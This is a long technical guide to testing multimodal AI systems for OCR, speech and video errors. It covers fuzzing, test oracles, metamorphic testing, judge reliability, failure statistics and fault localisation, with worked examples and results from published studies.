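Here "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5. Some remainders have no matching value because there are only four contrasts and three durations and offsets. For those remainders, the tester can use any value, including one that completes a suspicious combination.

These 25 clips always include the smallest letters at the faintest contrast, which 25 random clips would miss 28% of the time. But they can miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine. If the system fails only on signs that are small, faint and brief, the clips might show the small, faint sign only at the longest duration. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 100 clips, since font size, SNR and contrast alone have 5 × 5 × 4 combinations.

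Knowing how the system works can help more than a clever test design. In a pipeline, the OCR software receives no sound and the speech recogniser receives no pictures. The three visual settings have 60 combinations and the two audio settings have 15, so a tester can make 60 clips that use each visual combination once and each audio combination four times. These clips test each component on every combination of the settings relevant to it. The language model receives the output of both components, so for that step the 60 clips are only a sample of the 900 possible combinations.

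### Learning from earlier failures

All of these designs fix the clips in advance. Adaptive search instead follows the usual fuzzing loop, which mutates a clip, runs the system on it, scores the output and starts the next round from the clips that produced the worst errors.

The score works best if it has intermediate values. If the system reads "GATE 14" as "GATE I4", the character error rate rises above zero and the search can continue in that direction. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show when a clip came close to failing.

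Zhou and colleagues' hallucination fuzzer, Self-Adaptive Multimodal Fuzzing, searches this way. It has ten main operators, or types of change, five for text and five for images. It can add irrelevant text, claims of authority, distracting backgrounds, altered copies of the image or redundant instructions. It can also complicate the grammar, mention a wrong answer and deny it, or supply unrelated pictures and tell the model to use only one. Each operator has five strengths and can also be left out, so there are 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million.

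The search uses a pilot set of 20% of the questions to find a good combination for each type of error and question format. Zhou and colleagues tried two methods. The first, hill climbing, starts with a random combination, makes a small change and tests it on four questions. It keeps the change if the error score is at least as high as before. Hill climbing can get stuck when no small change helps, even if a very different combination would do better.

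The second method, which they call reinforcement learning, starts with 1,024 candidate combinations and tries each one once. It then repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest value of

average score + c √( ln(t + 1) / n )

where t is the number of steps so far, n is how often the search has tried that candidate, and c is a constant, 1 by default. The second term gives rarely tried candidates another chance. At the end, the search tests the best three on the whole pilot set.

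By default, the method runs 1,024 initial trials and then only 16 further steps, so more than 98% of the trials happen before the scores influence anything. It is mostly a broad random search, followed by a short round guided by the scores. It took 37 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with ten and a half hours on one GPU for hill climbing, so it used about half the total GPU time.

The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a hallucination. Newer versions have since replaced both commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

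| Model | Standard questions | Hill climbing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.76% | 39.34% | 42.65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.70% | 49.24% | 49.93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.68% | 36.38% | 38.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.97% | 48.87% | 51.27% |

Zhou and colleagues think the increases show that models become less grounded in the evidence under stress. Longer prompts could also explain the increases, since average prompt length grew from 122 to 2,042. They acknowledge that longer contexts often lead to longer answers, with more opportunities for error, and that evaluations should account for length.

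Prompt length probably doesn't explain all of the changes in error rates, because errors didn't rise in every category. GPT-5.2's error rate rose from 22.57% to 58.84% on questions about objects, hardly changed on knowledge questions (19.17% to 18.33%), and fell from 85.5% to 22.5% on questions that the image can't answer, where the correct response is to decline. Perhaps the added instructions to rely only on visible content made the model more willing to decline. This comparison is also confounded, because the search chose different operators for each category and some may have lengthened the prompts more than others.

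A better test would include a third version of every question, padded with harmless text to the same length as the fuzzed one. If a model's error rate were 30% on the originals, 40% on the padded versions and 43% on the fuzzed ones, length would account for most of the increase. Adding distracting scenes to a video also makes it longer, so the tester should compare the fuzzed video with the original plus an equal amount of blank footage.

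### Training a question generator

FuzzingRL trains one model to write questions that another gets wrong. Xu and colleagues sort the questions by 24 abilities, such as counting, reading text and judging which object is nearer, and by eight kinds of variation, such as paraphrase, negation and misleading context. Together these give 192 types of question.

The generator, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first learns the format from examples of all 192 types. In each round of training, it writes several questions about the same image and ability, using different variations. The target model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answers them, and a judge scores each question 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right and −1 if the image doesn't contain the answer. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring questions form a preference pair. Training on these pairs makes the generator favor questions like the higher-scoring one. Because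 both questions in a pair concern the same image and ability, the generator learns mainly which variations and wordings cause errors.

Xu and colleagues stopped training the question generator after four rounds, when the target's accuracy was 65.53%. More training lowered that accuracy further, but after about the fourth round the questions became less effective against three other models because the generator was starting to specialise in its target's quirks. About 7.75% of the final questions were unanswerable, too few to explain the drop in accuracy.

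The benefit of the training is less clear when the questions go to a different model. Xu and colleagues report that the trained generator fooled GPT-4o 34.47% of the time, but elsewhere they give GPT-4o's accuracy as 83.86%, an error rate of 16.14%. The 34.47% figure is exactly the target model's error rate, so it may be a mistake. If 16.14% is correct, the trained generator did little better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger untrained model that fooled GPT-4o 14.67% of the time when prompted with examples of the eight variations.

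### What video and sound would add

These two systems vary still images and written questions. Video adds timing, which greatly enlarges the search space. In our 12-second clip, a two-second sign can start on any of 301 frames, and a three-second announcement can start at 91 different times even if we only move it in steps of a tenth of a second. That gives 27,391 arrangements of the same sign and announcement, before any change to the font, voice or noise.

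Each trial also takes longer, because the tester has to encode the clip and the system has to process all of it. With the default settings, Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement-learning search needs 4,160 answers for each type of question before its final round. If a video service took 20 seconds per clip and handled one at a time, those answers would take about 23 hours. A tester with access to the components can save much of this time by running the OCR software on a single frame first and making full clips only for settings that look promising.

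### The dispute over neuron coverage

A search can favour inputs that produce new activity inside the network, as Odena and Goodfellow did, rather than inputs that produce wrong answers. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the simplest measure of this activity, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Unlike code coverage, it varies a lot between networks and inputs. In three networks that classify handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images reached neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

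Later measures are more detailed. Some divide each neuron's range into sections or count outputs outside the range seen in training. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also describes measures that follow patterns of activity across several layers. Researchers disagree about whether higher coverage leads a tester to more failures or only to more varied inputs.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They added altered text to a test set, using some versions that caused errors and others with harmless noise. The versions that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32% more than the harmless ones, so most of the increase came from adding new inputs. Coverage did reflect diversity in classification tasks, where it ranked test sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases.

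Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. Out of 10,000 inputs, random mutation produced 1,589 failures, basic neuron coverage 1,604, and a combination of three coverage measures 2,045. The combination produced 29% more failures than random mutation, which is a useful gain if coverage caused it. But the guided fuzzer put some altered texts back in the queue and altered them again, whereas the random baseline worked from the original texts. Repeated changes may cause more failures regardless of coverage. A fairer baseline would return the same number of altered texts to the queue at random. The researchers also give no running time for random mutation, so their results don't show which method finds more failures per hour.

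Some measures have more basic problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one called NLC, which measures how widely neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. In the paper's example, two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, for a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the tester has run more tests. NLC's inventors proposed counting only the tests that raise it, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, the order changed coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

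Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could guide a search, but they object to treating diversity as proof of good coverage. That weakens the case for using coverage to certify that testing is complete, but it doesn't contradict the finding that coverage tracks variety. On present evidence, neuron coverage is at best a modest help in finding failures. It also can't be measured in black-box fuzzing, whereas any tester can easily record which pairs of settings the clips have covered.

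### Why the failure rate is misleading

The bias that keeps FuzzingRL's figures from estimating accuracy on ordinary questions affects every adaptive search, and it can be large. Suppose small, faint signs make up 2% of the videos a service receives. The system fails on 60% of those and on 1% of the rest. The failure rate in use is then

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.2%

If 80% of the search's clips show small, faint signs, the measured failure rate will be about 48%, even though the system has not changed.

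Reweighting the result by how common each kind of clip is in use would not fully correct it. The search also favours the hardest examples within each kind, so the 60% failure rate would itself be too high. A separate random sample, drawn without regard to earlier failures, avoids this problem. If the system handles 300 such clips without error, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on clips of that sort is below about 1%. The sample still has to resemble the videos that people upload.

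### Finding the cause of a failure

A failing clip from an adaptive search usually has several unusual settings, most of which may be irrelevant to the failure. To find the smallest set that causes it, the tester changes one setting at a time back to an easy value. The tester keeps the easy value if the system still fails and restores the difficult one if it succeeds.

Suppose the system can't report the number on a sign that is small, faint and visible for half a second, while a voice gives only the closing time over loud noise. The reduction might go like this:

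| Change | Does it still fail? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the noise | Yes | Leave it out |
| Remove the voice | Yes | Leave it out |
| Enlarge the letters | Yes | Keep them large |
| Raise the contrast | Yes | Keep it high |
| Show the sign for two seconds | No | Return to half a second |

The remaining clip shows a large, clear sign too briefly, which suggests that frame sampling caused the failure. The tester should check that the wrong answer stays the same after each change, since a change can remove one failure and introduce another. If the original failure had more than one cause, making the changes in a different order may also produce a different minimal clip.

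When reducing a failing video, cutting off the last six seconds can change which frames the system samples, so the failure may disappear for a reason unrelated to the missing content. Replacing unwanted parts with blank frames and silence is safer because it keeps the original length. Random variation can also make a failure seem to disappear. If a clip fails 60% of the time, it has a 40% chance of passing a single run and looking fixed, but only about a 1% chance of passing five in a row.

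A search can easily return 300 failing clips that share one fault. After reducing each clip, the tester can group those that have the same remaining settings, the same kind of error (missing, altered or invented content) and, in a pipeline, the same component where the correct information first disappears. Differences in wording don't reliably indicate different faults. Xu and colleagues found that 91.5% of the questions their generator wrote about an image were distinct, but many failures followed a few patterns, such as counting more than five objects.

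Grouping can also hide faults. Two clips may both lose the gate number, one because the system never sampled the sign and the other because a filter removed the text. An omni-modal model has no transcript or OCR output to tell these faults apart, so the tester has to rely on the reduced settings. Developers can check a group by fixing the suspected fault and rerunning every clip. Any clip that still fails has another cause and belongs in a different group.

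## How does a tester know that an answer is wrong?

A search for failures is only as good as its oracle, the method used to decide whether an answer is wrong. Four kinds of oracle are common. The tester can compare the answer with the script that produced the clip. Metamorphic testing checks whether the answers to two related clips are consistent with each other. Differential testing gives the same clip to several systems and examines where they disagree. A person or another model can also judge the answer. Any of these oracles can report a fault that doesn't exist or pass a wrong answer.

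### Comparing the answer with the script

For the gate clip, the oracle can be a line of code that checks whether the answer contains "14". This option uses the fewest resources and is the most reliable, provided that the finished clip matches its script and only one answer is right.

Speech often has more than one right transcript. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) had one person read 106 English messages aloud, and the reader added, dropped or changed words in 85 of them. Google's Gemini transcription model has a setting that removes repeats and self-corrections. On recordings from a quiet room, this setting lowered the word error rate from 6.9% to 3.9% when the team scored the transcripts against the script. It raised the rate from 3.7% to 4.6% when they scored the same recordings against a record of what the reader had said, though that difference could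 be chance. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) reports that the ranking of 11 recognisers on stuttered speech also depends on which transcript counts as correct. A tester who puts "um" or a repeated word in a script should therefore decide in advance whether the right transcript includes it.

An automatic check that uses a speech recogniser may not catch a synthetic voice that departs from the script. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), the recogniser wrote the whole Dutch word "blazen" for a recording that stops partway through it. If a recogniser similarly completed a half-spoken "fifteen", the tester would keep the clip and later record an error when another system interpreted the word as "fifty".

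### Treating "1" and "one" as the same

Normalising text, so that "1" and "one" count as the same, removes some false errors. Mansoor and colleagues first left numbers as written and found that differences in number format made up 16.1% of the English errors of OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe. When they rescored the quiet recordings with normalised text, every system's word error rate fell by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

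Normalisation can also hide real errors. The rules of Lau and colleagues strip punctuation before converting numerals, so "1.5" and "15" both become "fifteen", and a transcript with ten times the spoken dose of medicine would count as correct. The rules would also remove the minus sign from a temperature. Comparing numbers by value before removing any punctuation is safer, and keeping the original transcript lets someone check what the user would have seen.

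Some differences that nobody could hear remain after normalisation. For example, a recogniser that writes "Bessie" for "Bessy" has made no mistake about the sound. The simplest remedy is to keep such words out of the script.

### Metamorphic relations

Sometimes the tester doesn't know the right answer, for instance when editing real footage that nobody has labelled. A metamorphic relation makes it possible to test anyway. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

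Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system under test, x₁ is the original input and x₂ is the altered one. If x₁ and x₂ have the relation Rᵢ, the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must have the relation Rₒ. If they don't, the pair counts as a violation.

For OCR, one such relation is that a slight rotation should not change the text. If x is a frame and rot(x, θ) is the same frame turned by θ degrees, then

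|θ| ≤ 3 ⇒ OCR(rot(x, θ)) = OCR(x)

Rotating a frame slightly can change the correct OCR output for text near the edge of the picture. Turning a frame 1280 pixels wide by 3 degrees moves the ends of a full-width line up or down by about 33 pixels, so a subtitle close to the bottom may lose letters at one end.

Larger alterations may change what the text says. Wildandyawan and Nishi (2020), in *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring*, drew the digits 0 to 9 in one font and made 3,906 new images by changing the length of individual strokes. They assumed that each altered digit was still the same digit. Three neural networks of very different sizes misread 38.8%, 39.0% and 38.8% of the images. The rates might be so similar because many of the altered digits no longer looked like the originals, or because the networks shared a weakness, since all three had learned from the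 same handwritten digits. Showing the images to people would help to distinguish these explanations.

For speech recognition, faint noise should leave the transcript unchanged. If x is the speech, n is the noise and a is the gain, then

SNR(x, a n) ≥ 15 dB ⇒ ASR(x + a n) = ASR(x)

after normalisation. The trouble is that the SNR is an average. Suppose the announcement lasts three seconds and the noise is a single burst of a tenth of a second. All the noise energy falls within one-thirtieth of the time, which makes the noise about 15 dB stronger during the burst than on average. A clip with an average SNR of 15 dB then has an SNR of about 0 dB at that moment. If the burst lands on the quiet end of "fifteen", people may not be able to tell it from "fifty" either, and a changed transcript isn't a fault.

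For video timing, a system that reports when an event happens should follow the event when it moves. If a sign appears d seconds later in clip v₂ than in v₁, and nothing else differs, then

when(v₁) = [s, e] ⇒ when(v₂) = [s + d, e + d]

within some tolerance, because a system that samples one frame per second can't report exact times. This relation fails if the sign appears twice and the question asks for its first appearance. Moving the first sign past the second makes the second one the right answer. With real footage, the event may also depend on what surrounds it. Someone can't put a cup back before picking it up.

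Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*, using videos of everyday activities and moving an action to another point in each video. They measured overlap as the time the predicted and true intervals share, divided by the total time the two cover. If a system places our sign at 3.5 to 5.5 seconds instead of 3 to 5, the overlap is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6. An answer counted as correct if the overlap was at least 0.5. In one dataset, Gemini 1.5 Flash still located 71.7% of the actions it had located correctly before the move, while GPT-4o still located 32.8% of its own. Both models are long out of date, but the test can be run unchanged on newer ones.

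Cho and colleagues tested three language models with 36 relations, using text only, and checked 967 violations by hand. About 62% were real faults. Many of the rest came from alterations that changed the meaning, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others came from questions with several right answers. For example, a model can correctly call Charles II either the son or the successor of Charles I, but the comparison counted the two answers as a contradiction.

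A satisfied relation is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. In about 27% of their tests, the relation held even though the answer to the original input was wrong. For example, a recogniser that wrongly transcribes a word as "fifty" both with and without noise passes the noise test.

### Several recognisers, one clip

*CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021) describes an extended version of CrossASR, the tool that Lau and colleagues used. The tool gives the TTS audio of each sentence to several recognisers, including the one under test, and compares every transcript with the original sentence. A clip is successful if the recogniser under test returns the right sentence, failed if that recogniser is wrong but at least one other is right, and indeterminable if all of them are wrong, because the TTS program may have produced bad audio. The other recognisers show that the audio is usable,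 and the original sentence is still the standard for a correct transcript.

Suppose recogniser A is under test and B and C are the other recognisers. Three clips use different voices, and in each clip's script the gate closes at "nine fifteen".

| Clip | A | B | C | Label for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nine fifteen | nine fifteen | nine fifty | Successful |
| 2 | nine fifty | nine fifteen | nine fifty | Failed |
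| 3 | nine fifty | nine fifty | nine fifty | Indeterminable |

Clip 2 shows why CrossASR doesn't use a majority vote. Two of the three recognisers returned "fifty", so a vote would have marked B wrong, although it was the only one that was right. If A were the only recogniser available, clips 2 and 3 would look the same, and the tester would have to listen to both.

The number of failures this method finds in a recogniser depends on which others it is tested with, so a failure count means little without the list of recognisers. Asyrofi and colleagues first tested four recognisers against one another and found 1,934 failures among them. When they added a fifth, the count for the original four rose to 2,268, although none of the four had changed. The fifth had correctly transcribed some clips that the other four got wrong, so those clips changed from indeterminable to failed.

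The tool also trains a classifier on earlier results to choose sentences that are likely to cause failures. With five recognisers and the same time limit, it found 2,577 failures with the best classifier and 1,574 without one.

### When every system makes the same mistake

In clip 3, either the voice said "fifty", or it said "fifteen" and all three recognisers transcribed it incorrectly. CrossASR can't distinguish these cases, so it never counts a fault that every recogniser shares as a failure. A later tool, *ASDF* (Yuen, Pang and colleagues, 2023), generates new sentences by altering those that caused failures, for example by changing the tense, and discards any new sentence that no recogniser transcribes correctly. This removes unusable audio, but also some of the most serious faults.

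Speech recognisers fail on the same recordings often enough to matter. Mansoor and colleagues ran eleven recognisers on 220 non-English recordings, and every system had a word error rate above 30% on 21 of them. Twenty of the 21 were in Emirati or Saudi Arabic. Some of the errors may only be spelling differences, since Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, but CrossASR would still have labelled all 21 recordings indeterminable.

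When a speech recogniser gets a synthetic recording wrong, a recording of a person saying the same words helps to show whether the recogniser or the synthetic voice is at fault. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, gave human and synthetic versions of the same sentences to three recognisers. All three recognised the name "Phoebe" in the human recording but in none of the eight synthetic versions, where they usually transcribed it as "fuby" or "pube". This suggests that the synthetic voice mispronounced it. However, all three missed 21.6% of very rare words even when a person read them, and the comparison cannot show the source of the error for those words.

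Large language models share mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure is higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so agreement between the best systems is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. Differential testing of video models has the same problem if the models learned from similar data.

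### People and models as judges

A script can check whether an answer gives the correct number from a sign, but code that decides whether a two-paragraph summary is accurate is harder to write. Testers often use a language model to check such summaries because human reviewers are slow and expensive.

Xu and colleagues used both GPT-4o and people to judge answers in FuzzingRL. They ran GPT-4o five times on each answer and accepted its verdict if at least four runs agreed and each of those runs reported a confidence of at least 0.90. Otherwise, a person decided. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels in 88.12% of the confident cases and 61.14% of the rest.

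The rule helps pick out the harder cases, but about one time in eight it still accepts a verdict that people would dispute. Asking the same model five times shows whether it is consistent, but a model can be consistently wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models all answered 6 of 46 difficult science questions incorrectly, and the wrong answers that models shared tended to be confident. Xu and colleagues had people score the final evaluation, so the judge's mistakes mainly affected which questions the generator learned to write.

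Judge errors do the most damage when the system under test rarely fails. Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of clips, and a judge catches 90% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The measured failure rate is

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.7%

and nearly three-quarters of the reported failures are correct answers. An overall agreement figure such as 88% doesn't reveal this, because it combines both kinds of mistake. A tester can measure each kind by giving the judge some answers that are known to be right and some with deliberate errors.

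Narrow questions also help. "Does this summary give 9:15 as the gate's closing time?" leaves less room for error than "Is this summary accurate?", although it won't reveal an invented detail elsewhere in the summary. A human judge who has just read the script may hear "fifteen" in unclear audio because they expect it, so judges should write down what they hear before they see the script.

### Repeated runs and control clips

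One wrong answer may be a fluke, so it helps to repeat the test. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 tests that had failed and ran each one nine more times. Only 28% failed all ten runs, while 62% failed at least six. But repetition didn't separate real faults from mistakes by the oracle. In the sample they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the violations that weren't faults failed every time.

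To find out whether an alteration caused a failure, the tester needs a control, which is the same clip without the alteration. Suppose a tester makes 100 pairs of clips that differ only in letter size, with a different gate number in each pair:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answers right | 80 |
| Both answers wrong | 5 |
| Only the small letters fail | 13 |
| Only the large letters fail | 2 |

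The system fails on 18% of the small signs and 7% of the large ones, a difference of 11 percentage points. Only the 15 pairs with different results are evidence about the effect of letter size, and they split 13 to 2. If size made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 18 points. Without the pairing, it would be about 2 to 20.

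Word error rates need a different calculation, because one badly transcribed clip can contain dozens of errors. Mansoor and colleagues used a bootstrap. This method draws a new set of clips at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result, thousands of times over. The interval spans the middle 95% of those results. On 16 whispered messages, Zoom's recogniser had a word error rate 25.8 points higher than GPT-Live-Transcribe's, with an interval of 10.3 to 51.7. Each draw used the same clips for both systems. One person read all the messages, so the interval doesn't cover variation between speakers.

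### What no failures in n trials means

If a system fails on a fraction p of clips, it passes n independent clips in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It gives the earlier figure of about 1% for 300 clips without a failure. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

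The trials have to be independent. Running 30 clips ten times each doesn't count as 300 trials, because a system that handles a clip correctly once will probably do so again. The oracle also has to detect the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If an oracle catches only half of all wrong answers, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

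Above all, the bound on the failure rate applies only to the kind of clip that the generator makes. If the generator always draws white horizontal letters on plain grey, 300 successes provide no bound for vertical signs or shaky phone footage. The system could fail on every vertical sign and still pass all 300 tests. More successes on clips from the same generator would lower the bound but still wouldn't cover those cases. Similarly, results on synthetic speech may not hold for human voices.

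### Finding the component at fault

Once the tester is confident that an answer is wrong, the next job is to find where the error began. In a pipeline, the tester can follow the information through each step. For the gate clip, the checks are:

| Step | What to inspect | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | The extracted frames and sound | The sign at 3 to 5 seconds, the voice at 6 to 9 |
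| Frame sampling | The times of the chosen frames | At least one between 3 and 5 seconds |
| OCR | Its text before and after filtering | GATE 14 |
| Speech recogniser | The transcript | A closing time of 9:15 |
| Prompt | The text sent to the language model | Both the gate number and the time |

If the prompt is correct and the answer is wrong, the fault is in the language model. If the transcript wrongly contains "fifty", the recogniser's error probably caused the wrong answer, but the language model may have ignored the transcript and made an unrelated mistake. The tester can find out by replacing the transcript with the correct one and rerunning only the last step. If the answer is still wrong, there is a second fault.

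Errors that seem from the transcript to be the speech recogniser's fault can also come from a component that is easy to overlook. Many services run a small speech detector to pick out the stretches of audio that contain speech. Mansoor and colleagues found that their installation of Qwen3-ASR left out 32.2% of whispered words, which fell to 5.7% after they made its speech detector less strict. Whisper's word error rate on whispered speech was 10.1% when the model received all the audio and 51.4% when a detector called Silero first removed what it classed as silence.

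This works less well on a commercial service. When the same team turned off end-of-speech detection in one of AssemblyAI's recognisers, the share of whispered words that were missing fell only from 25.7% to 22.7%. They couldn't tell whether a hidden speech detector or the recogniser itself dropped the words that were still missing.

When a model takes in sound directly, comparing it with a similar pipeline that transcribes speech first can provide indirect evidence of where an error arose. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares Ultravox, which processes speech without a separate transcript, with a pipeline built on a matching language model. When both sorted a news story under the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of the cases where both erred, so those errors probably came from the language model. On film reviews,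 where one missing "not" can reverse the meaning, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript.

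## What does generated text reveal about OCR?

When a system returns the wrong text from a sign, it may have misread the letters or replaced them with a more likely word. Correctly spelled signs rarely separate these two faults, because the likely word is usually the right one. Testers therefore generate signs that show a misspelled or meaningless string in clear letters. An accurate system copies the string as written, while one that relies on expected words will "correct" it.

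The test mainly compares two OCR designs. Traditional OCR programs such as Tesseract recognise the characters on a line with little information about which words are likely. Vision-language models generate the text one token at a time with a language model. Some are general-purpose, and others have had extra training on documents for OCR.

### Copying a misspelled word

Suppose a sign shows "prbolem" and the system returns "problem". The correct transcript is the misspelling, because that is what the sign shows. Two of its seven letters are wrong in the output, so

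CER = (2 + 0 + 0) / 7 ≈ 29%

If the tester mistakenly scored against the dictionary word, the altered output would have a CER of zero and an exact copy would have a CER of 29%.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 15 systems with 1,455 rendered pages of ordinary web text in English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers changed about 5% of the characters on each page. One version scrambled the letters inside words, another replaced whole words with random letters, and a third used look-alike letters, as in "stsndord" for "standard".

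On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of the two traditional programs by at most 0.72 percentage points. The increases were 0.10 to 3.42 points for the five specialised models and up to 6.90 points for the general ones. But the error rate of Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, rose by no more than 0.23 points, so the type of system is only a rough guide to the size of the increase. A small increase doesn't mean a system is accurate. Scrambling Korean words hardly affected Tesseract, but it already got 40% of the words wrong on unaltered Korean pages.

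The table shows error rates per word for five of the systems on English pages, before and after scrambling. The last column gives the share of errors on scrambled words in which the system restored the original spelling.

| System | Clean pages | Scrambled words | Other words on the same pages | Errors that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.40% | 0.69% | 0.57% | 0% |
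| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 0.35% | 0.60% | 0.41% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 0.40% | 3.95% | 2.93% | 31.3% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised) | 0.42% | 4.81% | 3.76% | 58.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B (general) | 1.34% | 10.40% | 7.89% | 46.4% |

The last column gives percentages of errors, so it makes the problem look larger than it is. olmOCR got 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong and restored the original in 58.6% of those cases, or about 2.8% of all scrambled words.

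Most of the errors were in unscrambled words. An average English page had 599 words, about 44 of them scrambled. At olmOCR's error rates, that means about two errors among the scrambled words and 21 among the rest, compared with two or three on a whole clean page. Lee and colleagues suspect that the rewriting and the extra errors have a common cause. The averages can't confirm this, since a few pages with skipped lines could produce the same rates. Whatever the cause, a tester who scores only the scrambled words would miss most of the errors.

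To see when rewriting happens, the team highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word. It restored 4.9% of the scrambled words but none of the random strings. The model restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. By the rule of three, the true rate for longer words could still be as high as about 2%.

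Lee and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations for each word before and after scrambling. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of words whose activations changed least. This fits the idea that the model substitutes a real word when the altered one resembles it closely enough. Short scrambled words are therefore more useful than random strings for detecting rewriting, because random strings have no original spelling for the model to recover.

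Asking Qwen3-VL-4B not to correct anything helps somewhat. With that instruction, scrambling raised its word error rate by 1.07 points instead of 2.04, but its error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. On these figures, the instruction reduces total errors only if more than about 38% of pages are like the scrambled ones.

### Word order, spelling and random strings

A language model can guess unclear text from which words tend to follow one another and which letters form a word. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested these two clues separately in Ancient Greek and Arabic, using two traditional recognisers and five vision-language models. In one set of rendered pages they shuffled whole words. In the other they moved letters within and between words, keeping the word lengths the same. The table shows the range of median increases in CER,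 in percentage points, for the most heavily altered text.

| Systems | Word order, Greek | Word order, Arabic | Letters, Greek | Letters, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two traditional | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.38 to 0.00 | 2.79 to 6.05 | 2.53 to 5.65 |
| Five vision-language | 0.17 to 0.62 | 0.00 to 1.65 | 12.61 to 42.45 | 10.55 to 26.24 |

Unfamiliar spelling raised error rates far more than unfamiliar word order did, and it raised them more for every vision-language model than for either traditional program. The models may have been replacing nonsense with real words, but the higher error rates don't prove this, because unusual letter sequences may also be harder for them to produce.

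The team investigated this on scans of real Greek books by calculating how much the image contributed to each token of the output:

gain = log p(token | image, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

A low gain means that the model would have been almost as likely to produce the token without seeing the page. When olmOCR wrote a wrong word, the gain was lower than for its small mistakes with accents, which suggests it was guessing. For Qwen3-VL-8B it was higher, so those wrong words did depend on the image. Two models can make the same visible error for different reasons, and a fix for one may not work for the other.

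DeepSeek-OCR, a specialised model that compresses a page image into a small number of tokens, depended most on plausible wording when it had the least visual detail. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 112 rendered English pages, with important words replaced by absurd ones, such as "breadboxed" for "published". In the most compressed setting, Tiny, the replacements reduced precision (roughly, the share of the output that is correct) from 88.0% to 76.8%. In the Base setting, which uses more tokens, precision fell only from 97.9% to 97.3%. Small signs in video may be vulnerable for the same reason, especially if a system shrinks its frames to save tokens.

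Liang and colleagues also swapped two letters in 10% of the words. Precision fell by 9.9 points for Tiny and 4.2 for Base, and in one example the model turned "ayreadl" back into "already". Their results for fully shuffled words are less reliable, because the detailed figures are identical for 5% and 10% of words shuffled.

The largest drops came when they replaced every word with random letters in mixed case:

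| System | Ordinary text | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (general) | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR-3B (specialised) | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 (traditional pipeline) | 94.4% | 89.5% |

PaddleOCR's result shows that most of the random text was legible. Liang and colleagues conclude that traditional pipelines are more robust in general, but their experiment gives only one working example. The other pipeline they tested, MinerU, scored below 10% even on ordinary text because it treated the whole page as a single block.

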